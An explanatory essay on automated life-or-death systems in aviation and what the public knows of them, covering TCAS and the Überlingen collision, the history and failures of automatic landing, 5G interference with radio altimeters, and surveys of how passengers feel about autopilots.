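# Public awareness and debate about automated systems that make life-or-death decisions

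## Machine decisions about life and death, and what the public knows of them

Automated systems now make many decisions that human lives depend on. Computers in airliners tell pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are at risk of colliding. Other machines land aircraft in fog, determine whether a patient in cardiac arrest needs an electric shock, brake cars, or rank patients waiting for a liver. People constantly argue about some of these systems, especially driverless cars. Others came into service with almost no public debate, which is hard to interpret because people may accept a system, trust whoever runs it, or never have heard of it.

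Automation is a broad category with a long history. In *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), the National Academy of Engineering's record of a forum of American engineers, Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab defined it as a device or system that does, partly or wholly, what a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. His early example was Austria's 1849 attack on Venice with unmanned balloons carrying explosives.

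An automated life-critical decision is a choice between courses of action that a machine makes using rules or models fixed beforehand. A person used to make the choice or could make it, and somebody's survival directly depends on it. The balloons over Venice do not qualify because they chose nothing once they were in the air. A program that scores loan applicants does choose, but nobody's survival directly depends on the score. "Decision" here means that a calculation settled an outcome that could have gone another way, and does not imply that the machine deliberates.

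Designers choose the rule for a life-or-death decision years before a computer applies it, often within a second, to a particular situation. Their choice determines how the machine will treat every later case of the same kind. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, told the engineers' forum that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", and that law and ethics treat premeditated choices differently. A driver who swerves on instinct has a fraction of a second to react, but an engineer has months to specify the swerve and can reasonably face questions about who would be in its path. There is no time for public debate just before a collision, so people can debate only the designers' choice, and only if those outside the design office know about it.

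### Who has the last word

Machines differ in their decision authority, that is, in who has the last word at the moment of action. Four degrees cover most cases.

- The machine advises. Software that estimates the risk of cancer from a scan passes its estimate to a doctor, who can disregard it. Nothing happens until the doctor acts.
- The machine acts unless somebody vetoes it. Ito described unmanned aircraft under "management by exemption": the system shows the operator its decision and begins to carry it out, and the operator can stop it. An operator who does nothing has let it proceed.
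- The machine acts, but a person can override it. Autoland, the equipment that flies an airliner's approach and touchdown, works under a crew who can take back the controls. It does not submit each correction for approval, so the crew have to notice for themselves that something is wrong.
- The machine must be obeyed. The collision-avoidance computer in airliners issues instructions that pilots have to follow, even when an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite.

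In the standard procedure, pilots respond to the collision-avoidance computer's instructions by disconnecting the autopilot and flying the manoeuvre by hand. The computer has authority over the manoeuvre without directly controlling the aircraft, so the written rules about when to obey it matter as much as its software.

### The collision-avoidance computer

The system is called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), or ACAS in international rules. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, serious work on such devices began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress made TCAS compulsory after another collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. European states required it in larger airliners from January 2000.

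TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer ground radar, and works out from the replies how far away each aircraft is, how high and in which direction. Its main quantity is a time, which engineers call tau:

tau = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which that distance is shrinking

Tau approximates the number of seconds left before the aircraft are closest. At cruising altitude, a tau below 48 seconds can set off a "traffic advisory", which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. Below 35 seconds, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", which tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn.

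Two of these computers would do more harm than good if both ordered a climb. To prevent this, they exchange messages once a second over the transponders' data link. Before selecting a direction, each computer checks for a message from the other aircraft. If one has arrived, it normally takes the opposite direction. If none has, it selects the direction that best suits the geometry of the encounter and sends a message restricting the other aircraft to the opposite one. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier, so its computer chooses first. When both detect it at once and select the same direction, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses. The number has no bearing on safety or on who is aboard, and only has to produce the same answer in both cockpits.

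The designers knew from their safety studies that TCAS would itself cause some near-collisions but would cut the total to less than a tenth of what it would have been without the system. Putting it into service meant exposing a few people to a danger they would otherwise have avoided in order to spare many more. Most people would probably make the same choice, but it is still a decision about lives, and engineers and regulators made it long before any particular flight.

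### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The system's worst failure came from a dispute over authority. A Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flown by two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, by Lake Constance. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's federal accident investigators, the BFU, used the recorders to reconstruct the last minutes second by second.

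A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft, working at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and put the radar into a reduced mode that lacked its visual conflict warning. The controller did not know that the warning was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

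At 21:34:42, Universal Time, traffic advisories sounded in both cockpits. The aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, which put them roughly 49 seconds from closest approach. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew were starting to do so at 21:34:56, when the Boeing's crew received a resolution advisory to descend and the Tupolev's crew received one to climb. The aircraft were then 7.11 nautical miles apart and about 35 seconds from closest approach. The instructions were assigned this way because the Boeing happened to be some 25 to 50 feet lower.

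The Boeing's captain descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their own descent by radio, but the controller had turned to a third aircraft on another frequency and did not take in the message. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

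The planes collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. Either set of instructions would probably have been enough alone. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The planes would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS.

The designers' earlier choices also mattered. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its instructions if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would have made pilots lose trust in it. One condition was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate. Eight seconds before impact they were still less than 100 feet apart in height, and TCAS had not reversed its instructions. The next version, whose standard dates from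 2008, has logic for cases where both aircraft climb or descend together.

The Tupolev's crew had contradictory rules. Their operations manual described visual lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Another passage prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warned against opposite manoeuvres in a technical annex, but its operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident. Three months after the collision, it asked ICAO to make TCAS resolution advisories binding regardless of a controller's instructions.

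In Britain, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to respond to a resolution advisory immediately, to follow it even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". A traffic advisory does not take priority over the controller. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety notice for pilots, reminded crews of this after several had departed from a controller's instructions because of one.

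Pilots do not always have to obey an advisory. They may refuse one that would endanger the aircraft, and the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. American guidance adds an exception for crews who can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. European regulators are more cautious about relying on what crews see. EASA's *ACAS II*, a safety bulletin from the European Union's aviation agency, warned that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they thought they could see.

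The case for giving the machine priority rests on the information available to each party in the last half-minute. The controller at Überlingen had no automatic signal that TCAS had issued an instruction, and neither crew could count on knowing what the other had heard. Only the paired computers had the avoidance instructions for both aircraft. The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should keep the final decision, but observed that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

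TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, its instructions can conflict with the need to avoid rising ground, and an airliner carries only one unit, with no backup. These weaknesses justify the narrow exceptions, but not leaving the ordinary case to each crew's judgement, because a crew that departs from its instruction can cancel the separation the other crew gains by following theirs.

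Later incidents fit that reasoning. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, described a case in which a controller's instructions to two airliners contradicted their TCAS advisories. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. The journalist David Learmount reported another case, in which a Boeing 767 pilot followed a controller's instruction to climb despite an advisory to descend. The other aircraft also climbed, as its own advisory required, and the two missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Two incidents are weak evidence, and the second shows that pilots may not follow an advisory even when the rule is clear.

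### Awareness, familiarity, acceptance and scrutiny

Familiarity means having used or lived with a system, with or without knowing what it decides. A frequent flyer, for example, has lived with TCAS for decades and may never have heard its name. Awareness means knowing that a machine is making the decision. Acceptance is a willingness to rely on the system, whether from knowledge, from trust in its operators or by default. Public scrutiny is open examination of the system by people outside the bodies that build, run and certify it.

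In practice, people's knowledge of an automated system, their experience of it, their acceptance of it and outside scrutiny of it can each exist without the others. A benefit claimant whose application passes through an eligibility program has some experience of it, but may not know that the program exists and might object on finding out. Someone boarding an aircraft for the first time accepts its automation on trust, with neither knowledge nor experience of it. A person can learn from the news that software reads medical scans and still have no experience of it, no wish to rely on it, and no assurance that any outsider has examined it. Investigators can also examine a system whether or not the public knows about it or approves of it. After the Überlingen mid-air collision, they published the alarm thresholds of the collision-avoidance system TCAS, the conditions for reversing its instructions,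 and the conflicting manuals.

Researchers on public opinion make similar distinctions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the words mean different things. "Trust" and related words appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, but only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

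### What surveys have asked

The broadest surveys measure awareness of artificial intelligence in general and find that it is almost universal. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026, and 97% were aware of AI. In the previous three months, 56% had used a program that generates text or speech, and 54% had used a digital assistant. The UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, also found near-universal awareness among people who are online. Most could explain the term at least partly, but deeper understanding varied widely.

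Knowing the term says little about whether people recognise an automated decision when one affects them. The best evidence on particular uses is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint survey with the Alan Turing Institute. It covered 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024, from a panel recruited at random, with a 62% response rate. The survey asked about eight specific uses, and the share of people who had heard of each varied enormously:

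| Use of AI | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 61% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 24% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% |

The remaining two were cancer risk assessment from scans and mental health chatbots. High awareness went with media coverage, and some of the less well-known technologies, such as assessments for loans and benefits, were already in use. Driverless cars were the use that most people had heard of, although they were not yet part of everyday life in Britain. They were also the least popular of the eight.

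Having "heard of" something is less than being aware of it in the sense used above. A patient may have heard that software assesses scans without knowing whether it assessed theirs. Small-group discussions suggest that this gap is real. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, on machine decisions in stroke diagnosis, hiring, credit and policing. Most participants did not regard such situations as common in their daily lives. The sample is too small to represent four countries, and the workshops predate ChatGPT, but they covered decisions, while the surveys mostly cover products.

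Of the eight uses in the 2025 survey, driverless cars and cancer assessment are the clearest cases of life-critical decisions. The list omits automatic landing, collision avoidance, defibrillators, the ranking of patients for transplants, and the automatic brakes in ordinary cars. Older surveys do little to fill these gaps. According to *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation by Modhvadia, a researcher on the project, polls before the project's first wave in 2022 had mostly covered AI in general, self-driving cars, facial recognition and automation in general.

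The label "AI" probably explains much of this. Biały and colleagues searched for studies using terms that included "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and their table of topics includes autonomous vehicles, healthcare and security but not aviation. TCAS follows fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago, and few pollsters would think of it as AI. A search for that term will tend to miss research on older automation, so the gap in the review does not prove that nobody has studied it. But because of that gap, the 97% figure does not measure how many people know about the machines their lives already depend on.

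## Automatic landing in airliners

Airlines have used automatic landing systems, known as autoland, on passenger flights since the 1960s. British engineers led much of the early work because fog, thickened by coal smoke, could close Heathrow for days at a time. British European Airways (BEA), the state airline with its main base there, encountered such fog more often than any other carrier.

### From the radio beam to the runway

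An airliner finds the runway with the instrument landing system (ILS), which consists of two radio transmitters on the ground and matching receivers on board. The localizer, beyond the far end of the runway, marks the centre line. The glide path transmitter, near the touchdown point, marks a slope of about 3 degrees down to that point.

The localizer transmits two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. For an approaching aircraft, the 90-hertz tone is stronger to the left of the centre line and the 150-hertz tone is stronger to the right. The receiver measures their difference in strength, which is zero on the centre line and grows in proportion to the aircraft's angle from it. The glide path transmitter works the same way vertically.

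Neither beam gives the height of the wheels above the runway, so the aircraft uses radio altimeters, which send a weak signal downwards and calculate the height from its reflection. Ordinary altimeters, which use air pressure, are too inaccurate for the last few feet.

The BFU, which investigated the Überlingen collision, explained in a later report how a Boeing 777 uses these signals:

1. The autopilot picks up the localizer and the glide path and follows both down, while the autothrottle controls the speed.
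2. At about 1,500 feet, the system arms the mode that will later steer along the runway. A display shows "LAND 3" or "LAND 2", depending on how much of the duplicate equipment is working.
3. At about 50 feet, the flare begins. The autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, and between 50 and 25 feet the thrust levers move back to idle.
4. Below 2 feet, rollout mode becomes active. After touchdown the autopilot uses the rudder and the nose wheel to follow the localizer along the runway.
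5. A pilot disconnects the autopilot with a switch on the control column and steers off the runway by hand.

The crew can abandon the landing by pressing a go-around button on the thrust levers, which makes the aircraft climb away. On the 777, this automatic go-around becomes unavailable once the computers detect that the aircraft is on the ground, meaning that the landing gear is less than 2 feet above the ground and at least one main wheel is bearing weight.

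### Why 100 feet is too late

On a 3-degree slope, an aircraft's distance from the touchdown point is its height divided by the tangent of 3 degrees, or about 19 times its height. At a height of 300 feet it has roughly 5,700 feet to go, and at 100 feet it has roughly 1,900.

Suppose that a small sideways correction takes 10 seconds. An aircraft flying at 180 knots covers about 3,040 feet in that time. If the pilot or autopilot starts the correction at a height of 300 feet, the aircraft finishes it about 2,700 feet before the touchdown point. If the correction starts at 100 feet, it ends 1,100 feet past that point.

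The permissible error therefore shrinks as the aircraft descends, and both the beam and the autopilot have to be more accurate for a landing than for an approach. Regulators deal with this by grading approaches according to how low the aircraft may go before the pilot must see the runway or its lights. The German rules that the BFU cites were:

| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
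|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIa | 50 to 100 feet | 200 metres |
| IIIb | Below 50 feet, or none | 75 metres |

The category applies to the aircraft, the crew and the airport together. In Category II and III weather, controllers have to keep other aircraft and vehicles away from the ILS antennas, because large metal objects bend the beams. They therefore space aircraft more widely, and the airport handles fewer flights. Controllers do not have to do this in Category I weather, because the pilots will see the runway before they land.

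### One accident in ten million landings

A target level of safety is the highest accident probability a regulator allows for an operation. For automatic landing, the British authorities set it at about one accident in ten million landings.

Nobody could have checked that figure by counting landings. If a system completes *n* landings without an accident, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating a rate of one in ten million would take some 30 million landings without an accident. BEA's Tridents, the airliners that did most to establish autoland in Britain, had made about 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. Even without an accident, that many landings would only have shown a rate below about one in 17,000. Engineers instead estimated how often each component would fail and used "fault trees", diagrams of the combinations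 of failures that could lead to an accident, to calculate the overall accident rate.

The calculation shows why autoland needs redundancy, or duplicate channels. Suppose a single autopilot channel fails once in 10,000 landings, and a failure close to the ground causes an accident. The accident rate would then be a thousand times the permitted rate. Adding a second channel makes a failure detectable, because the two outputs differ, but the difference doesn't show which channel is wrong. The system can only disconnect, and the pilot then has to take over in fog a few seconds from the ground.

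The Trident had three channels. If one differed from the other two, the system disconnected it and the landing continued. Oliver Stewart, a former test pilot, explained this "majority vote" to readers of the *Spectator* in 1963, as Stewart, in *Fog Landings for Airliners*, argued for bringing the equipment into ordinary service. Voting goes wrong only if at least two channels fail on the same landing. With a failure probability *p* for each channel, the chance of that is:

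3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*² = 3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

The 3 is there because three different pairs can fail. The target allows 10 accidents in 100 million landings, and in this made-up example double failures account for less than a third of that number.

The Vickers VC10, and later Concorde, used two channels, each with separate monitoring, instead of three. In early Trident systems, voting sometimes disconnected channels that were working properly but differed slightly. Engineers fixed this by letting the channels diverge a little before the switches tripped.

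Squaring *p* is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that once in a million landings something causes the same error in all three. That makes 100 cases in 100 million landings, more than thirty times the number of double failures and ten times the whole allowance. Adding a fourth channel would not help. The 2011 incident at Munich was a failure of this kind.

### Into service by stages

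The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government research group formed in 1945–46, demonstrated a complete automatic landing system in 1950. *Blind Landing*, by the unit's superintendent, Charnley, describes a single-channel version that followed the radio beams of the instrument landing system (ILS) for most of the approach. It then switched to a radio altimeter and magnetic cables on the ground, because the beams of the 1950s were not accurate enough close to the runway. Better antennas later made the cables unnecessary. By February 1963 the unit had made more than 10,000 automatic landings, according to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament.

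Lord Chesham, speaking for the government in that debate, described an intermediate stage called "auto flare". The equipment would control the aircraft vertically throughout the landing while the pilot kept it lined up with the runway. Full automatic landing would add sideways control. Many later accounts do not clearly distinguish the two stages.

On 10 June 1965, a BEA Trident from Paris landed at Heathrow with 80 passengers. The trade notice *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) described them as the first passengers to experience an automatic flare in scheduled service. British regulators had approved the two-channel equipment a week before. *The World's First Automatic Landing*, an article in the magazine *Airways*, overstates the achievement by presenting the flight as the first automatic landing by an airliner on a scheduled service. In November 1965 the Minister of Aviation, Roy Jenkins, told the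 Commons that a completely automatic system still needed more research before it could be certified for civil use (Hansard, 1965).

American companies were also working on automatic landing. *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965) describes equipment for regular airline operations that the American regulator had already certified for performance. Pan American said in its annual report for 1967, quoted in JPB Transconsulting's *Historic Events of February*, that it had made the first fully automatic approach and landing in scheduled service. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *The first autoland in commercial service?* dates the flight to 27 February 1967, when a Boeing 727 landed in New York, and puts the Trident's first full automatic landing with passengers in May of that year. The forum is weak evidence for the exact days, but the order fits the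 official statements.

In *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, Airbus training captain Christian Norden credits a French Caravelle with the first fully automatic landing with passengers, at Paris-Orly on 9 January 1969. It cannot have been the first, because a British newsreel had shown a VC10 landing automatically with passengers eight months earlier. According to the forum contributor, the Caravelle was the first to do it in fog thick enough to require it, with 200 metres' visibility. So BEA probably made the first automatic flare, Pan American the first complete automatic landing and the French the first in thick fog, though the only source for Pan American's claim is the airline itself.

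Most early passengers on these flights therefore landed automatically in weather that the pilots could have landed in themselves. A government spokesman, Lord Beswick, told the House of Lords in 1965 that airlines would first use the system in good visibility, partly to familiarise pilots with it. In 1969 he was still describing a move in stages towards landing in no visibility, beginning with 500 metres at Heathrow, Gatwick and Liverpool. The Trident received approval for Category IIIa landings in 1972. At each stage, crews gained experience while they could still see enough to correct a mistake.

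### What people argued about

Speakers in Parliament complained that automatic landing was taking too long. When Lord Chesham said in 1963 that he hoped to see the full system in the second half of the decade, Lord Shackleton replied that this was a long time to wait and suspected that it meant the early 1970s. Stewart was just as impatient. He thought the airlines' nervousness was understandable but wanted them to accept the small remaining risk, and he predicted that pilots and passengers would feel happier once "black boxes" handled fog.

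Two years later, according to Hansard (1965), Lord Braye again raised the delays to passengers and mail. He described people at the airport looking at fog-bound aircraft before a loudspeaker announced that theirs would not leave. He also said the equipment must obviously be "at least 97 per cent. fool-proof" before it carried passengers. He was speaking loosely, but three failures in every hundred landings would be 300,000 times the accident rate the engineers were prepared to accept. Nobody in the debate corrected him or mentioned the actual target.

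Lord Beswick, replying, called the subject "politically non-controversial". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was making his first speech in the Lords and appealing for the indulgence customarily given to newcomers. His remarks about confidence are more revealing. He called the pilots' complete confidence "essential" and gave it as a reason for introducing the system gradually, but he did not mention the passengers' confidence.

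Accidents added to the demand for automation. In October 1965 a BEA Vanguard crashed at Heathrow, killing 36 people. Within days the airline's chairman, Anthony Milward, said that a device called Autoland would make such accidents almost impossible, according to *Device To Prevent Landing Mishaps* (1965) in New Zealand's The Press. BEA was fitting it to all its Tridents at £50,000 per aircraft. The following week an MP asked whether the government would make BEA put completely automatic systems into its Vanguards as well. Jenkins was answering this question when he said that no such system had yet qualified. He added that the designers of the Vanguard, the type that had crashed, had not provided for the equipment.

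It is unclear how much passengers knew about automatic landings. British Movietone News' *Autoland* (1968), a newsreel item, reported that a VC10 had just landed at London on the automatic system, "unknown to the passengers" and with no help from the pilot. The item, which used footage from the airline, presented this as an achievement. Hansard (1969) records that in February 1969 Lord St Helens asked in the Lords whether passengers would be told if a machine was going to land their aircraft. The minister, Lord Beswick, answered that so far they had been told and had even received a free tie from the manufacturers. Both accounts may be true of different flights. The tie suggests that the passengers who were told were on special publicity flights, and Lord Beswick did not say what airlines would do once automatic landings became routine.

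There was some dissent, much of it from pilots. Lord Braye reported that many captains with 60 passengers aboard would much rather see the runway than depend on electronic apparatus. He favoured a successor to FIDO, the wartime system that burned fuel beside runways to clear fog, but ministers rejected the idea as expensive and of limited use. American officials preferred better instruments for pilots over full automation until they tested the British system on one of their own aircraft, starting in 1961. The forum thread on early autolands also cites the memoirs of Group Captain Frank Griffiths, who worked on wartime trials. According to his story, the Boeing 247 used in the trials could land itself reliably in the dark, but every pilot switched on the lights at about 100 feet.

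In *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, a later study from the government's own research establishment, Brown and Gurney noted that specialists had generally accepted that landing in visibility below 400 metres required an automatic system that could keep working after a failure. They argued that aircraft systems, lighting and the understanding of fog had changed enough to reconsider this.

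These objections concerned who should fly the aircraft and how soon. They were not a public controversy, but the surviving sources are mostly parliamentary exchanges, airline publicity and articles by enthusiasts. Pilots' unions could have objected strongly in negotiations with airlines without this appearing in these sources. The sources contain even less from passengers, whose views researchers began to test much later in experiments on autopilots and pilotless aircraft.

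### How many landings are automatic now

Very few airline landings are automatic. The British pilots' union BALPA puts the share below 1%. Patrick Smith, an airline pilot, gave National Geographic the same estimate in 2013 and said he saw only a few automatic landings a year. Both were correcting the popular belief that aircraft routinely land themselves, and a union has an interest in stressing how much its members still do. But there seems to be no better count. In the forum thread *How often do airliners use autoland?*, an engineer who had worked on autoland for two airliners said they knew of no requirement to record such landings except in the pilot's own logbook.

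Crews also use autoland for reasons other than fog. Norden recommended it to tired crews after a night flight, to pilots facing a low sun, and to a pilot whose colleague has fallen ill. A pilot still supervises these landings, whereas the emergency autoland in some small aircraft needs no pilot.

Norden also cited a European airline that made 725 automatic landings in three years. Five were unsuccessful, none with serious consequences. In one example, the equipment lost some of its redundancy at 500 feet. A failure rate of 1 in 145 is compatible with a target of one accident in ten million only because pilots normally take over when an automatic landing is unsuccessful. At Munich, the pilots tried to take over but could not for several seconds.

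### Munich, 3 November 2011

A Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was returning to Munich from Manchester with 162 people aboard. Visibility was 2 kilometres and the cloud base was 300 feet, which was Category I weather. The captain chose an automatic landing, as the airline's operations manual recommended in such conditions. The airline's manuals also warned that controllers would not be protecting the ILS beams and that pilots should guard the controls. The crew did not tell the controller they planned to land automatically, and no international rule required them to.

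The controller was working through a backlog of departures after the morning's fog. He let a regional jet take off ahead of the 777, with the spacing that Category I allowed. The regional jet climbed slowly and was still low in front of the localizer antenna when the 777 crossed the start of the runway.

From about 110 feet, the localizer signal became irregular. From about 30 feet, it falsely indicated that the aircraft was drifting right of the centre line, so the autopilot banked left. All three receivers were picking up the same false signal, so comparing them revealed no fault. The disturbance was also too brief for the ground monitors to register.

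The captain decided to go around, but nothing happened when he pressed the button. The sounds on the cockpit recording suggest that he pressed it just as the left wheels touched the runway, at which point the automatic go-around switched off, as Boeing had designed it to. Two seconds after touchdown he began to press the right rudder pedal, but this had no effect because the autopilot was still engaged. The 777 left the runway at 123 knots. The combined force of both pilots on the pedals then disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft swung back, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side, 42 seconds after passing the threshold. Nobody was hurt, and the only damage was to some crops.

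The crew formally had authority over the autopilot throughout, since a switch on either control column would have disconnected it. But they had prepared for an automatic go-around and used the button for that. The pilot who writes the website Code7700 made some allowance for the crew, because their airline encouraged autoland in such weather and they had learned to trust it every day, but he insisted that pilots must supervise automation "like you would a fledgling pilot".

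The danger was known before the incident. Four months earlier, Norden had described an automatic landing in New York in which an aircraft veered left and hit two runway lights after a jet had taken off ahead of it. A crosswind near the permitted limit and a poorly stabilised approach had contributed. Singapore Airlines had circulated an Australian safety notice about the same hazard to its pilots. After the Munich incident, the airline improved its simulator training, including practice with localizer errors below 50 feet. The BFU (2018) published its findings seven years after the event and argued that crews everywhere should have to tell controllers when they plan to land automatically in good weather.

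Telling controllers about an automatic landing may not be enough to protect the signals that guide it. On 10 September 2025, the crew of a Boeing 767 freighter approaching Sydney told air traffic control they were practising an automatic landing, and assumed controllers would keep other aircraft clear of the antennas. According to the ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026), a summary by Australia's transport safety investigators, the rules did not require this in such good weather, and two Airbus A380s taxied through the area. The glide path signal shifted and the autopilot pitched the nose down. The system warned the crew that it was in a degraded mode, but they continued for about another minute and were roughly 1,000 feet below the proper path when they levelled off. Boeing plans a software change for the 767 in 2027.

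In both cases the equipment responded to a wrong signal as its designers had specified. Both happened in fairly good weather, when the protections for automatic landing were not in force. Regulators and airports have prepared most thoroughly for fog, so an automatic landing in fog may be better protected than one in clear weather.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. It is the accident people most often associate with autoland, but it was not an automatic landing. A single autopilot was flying the approach, and a 737 needs two to land automatically.

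At about 1,950 feet, the left radio altimeter began to show minus 8 feet. The autothrottle used that altimeter and closed the throttles, as it would for the flare. Meanwhile, the autopilot, which used the right altimeter, raised the nose to stay on the glide path. The aircraft slowed until its wings lost lift, and the crew noticed too late to recover.

The 737 at Amsterdam had two radio altimeters, and the right-hand one was working. But the autothrottle used the left-hand reading and did not reject it when the two disagreed, so the second altimeter gave no protection. At Munich, by contrast, the computers did compare their three signals, but all three were wrong in the same way.

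### Radio altimeters and 5G

Radio altimeters were also central to the one recent public dispute involving automatic landing. They operate between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. In 2020 the American communications regulator, the FCC, opened frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to high-powered mobile networks. Altimeters detect faint reflections from the ground, and many could not filter out strong signals on nearby frequencies. A wrong height reading could cause the automatic landing system to cut the power or begin the flare at the wrong moment, with little time for a pilot to notice.

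As telephone companies prepared to switch on their 5G networks, the FAA barred airlines from certain operations that depend on altimeter data where there was 5G interference. In early 2022 this became a public dispute between airlines and telephone companies, mainly about cancelled flights and delayed networks. The telephone companies limited their transmitters around airports and put off full power for more than a year. US airlines finished a first round of altimeter upgrades by September 2023, according to Airways.

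The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) repeated that radio altimeters are unreliable if they suffer interference from the band that opened in 2020. The FCC is preparing to auction frequencies up to 4.14 gigahertz, which will cut the gap between the mobile networks and the altimeters from 220 megahertz to 60.

The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (July 2026) set a new minimum standard for radio altimeters in the 48 contiguous states. Airlines must meet it by 30 December 2030, one day before the new mobile services may start. Most other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. The FAA estimates the total cost at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion. Winners of the spectrum auction will pay most of it through a rebate for American operators.

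The proposal drew 50 comments, many from the aviation and wireless industries, and nearly all supported it. One individual asked whether it was necessary, since no systemic interference or unsafe behaviour had occurred and the existing restrictions had kept flying safe. But some of those restrictions are voluntary. The telephone companies have promised to limit their signals only until 1 January 2028, and the altimeters now in service could not withstand the full power that the original rules permit.

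## What passengers say about autopilots and aircraft without pilots

Airlines have been landing passengers automatically for almost sixty years, but such landings are rare, and the people aboard may never learn that theirs was one. At most, passengers have accepted them by default. To find out what people think when they do know, researchers have described flights to them and asked how they would feel.

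### Landing at night in fog

*From Fear to Trust* (Wynns and Amir, 2024) reports four online studies that come closest to testing the claim. In the first, 885 people rated how safe they would feel in 12 air travel situations. Wynns and Amir randomly assigned them to read that a human pilot was flying, that the autopilot was flying, or, in the control group, nothing about who was flying. They then grouped concerns that people rated in similar ways, and four clusters accounted for 67% of the variation in the answers. One cluster covered other passengers and disease, and another covered darkness, fog and haze. People were most averse to the autopilot at night and in poor visibility, where it has proven safety advantages.

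The next two experiments, with 1,191 and 1,240 people, used the same three groups and concentrated on an airliner landing at night in fog. Wynns and Amir preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to find a pattern by trying many comparisons. Again, people felt less safe when the autopilot was in use. The effect did not depend on their general anxiety, education or experience of air travel. Experience may have made no difference because passengers learn so little about what happens in the cockpit.

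A fourth preregistered experiment, with 1,208 people, compared a human pilot, an autopilot, and a pilot and autopilot working as a team. People felt safer with the team than with the autopilot alone. Wynns and Amir attributed part of this difference to less worry that the pilot would stop paying attention. In their statistical model, describing the pilot and autopilot as a team lowered this worry (a coefficient of −0.444), and people who worried more felt less safe (−0.366). The product of the two coefficients, about +0.16, estimates how much of the increase in felt safety came from reduced worry. The first link is experimental, but the second is only a correlation. People who felt unsafe for some other reason might also have been more likely to suspect that the pilot would stop paying attention.

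These results count against the claim that people accept automatic landing, if accepting it means being comfortable with it once they know about it. It is harder to tell how uncomfortable they are, because the work seems to have appeared only as a poster, which charts the average ratings without giving the figures. In samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and people who feel less safe may still feel fairly safe.

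The comparison also leaves out the choice passengers would face. In fog thick enough to require autoland, the crew cannot land by hand, so without it they would have to wait or divert to another airport. Someone who prefers a human pilot in general might still prefer an automatic landing to a delay or diversion.

The worry about inattentive pilots has some basis. Undark (2019) described how pilots of highly automated aircraft can lose track of what is happening, and cited Air France flight 447 as a probable example. Its airspeed sensors failed over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot turned itself off, and the crew could not work out what was wrong. Calling the pilot and autopilot a team accurately describes what crews are supposed to do, but it could mislead passengers into thinking that pilots will always catch an error.

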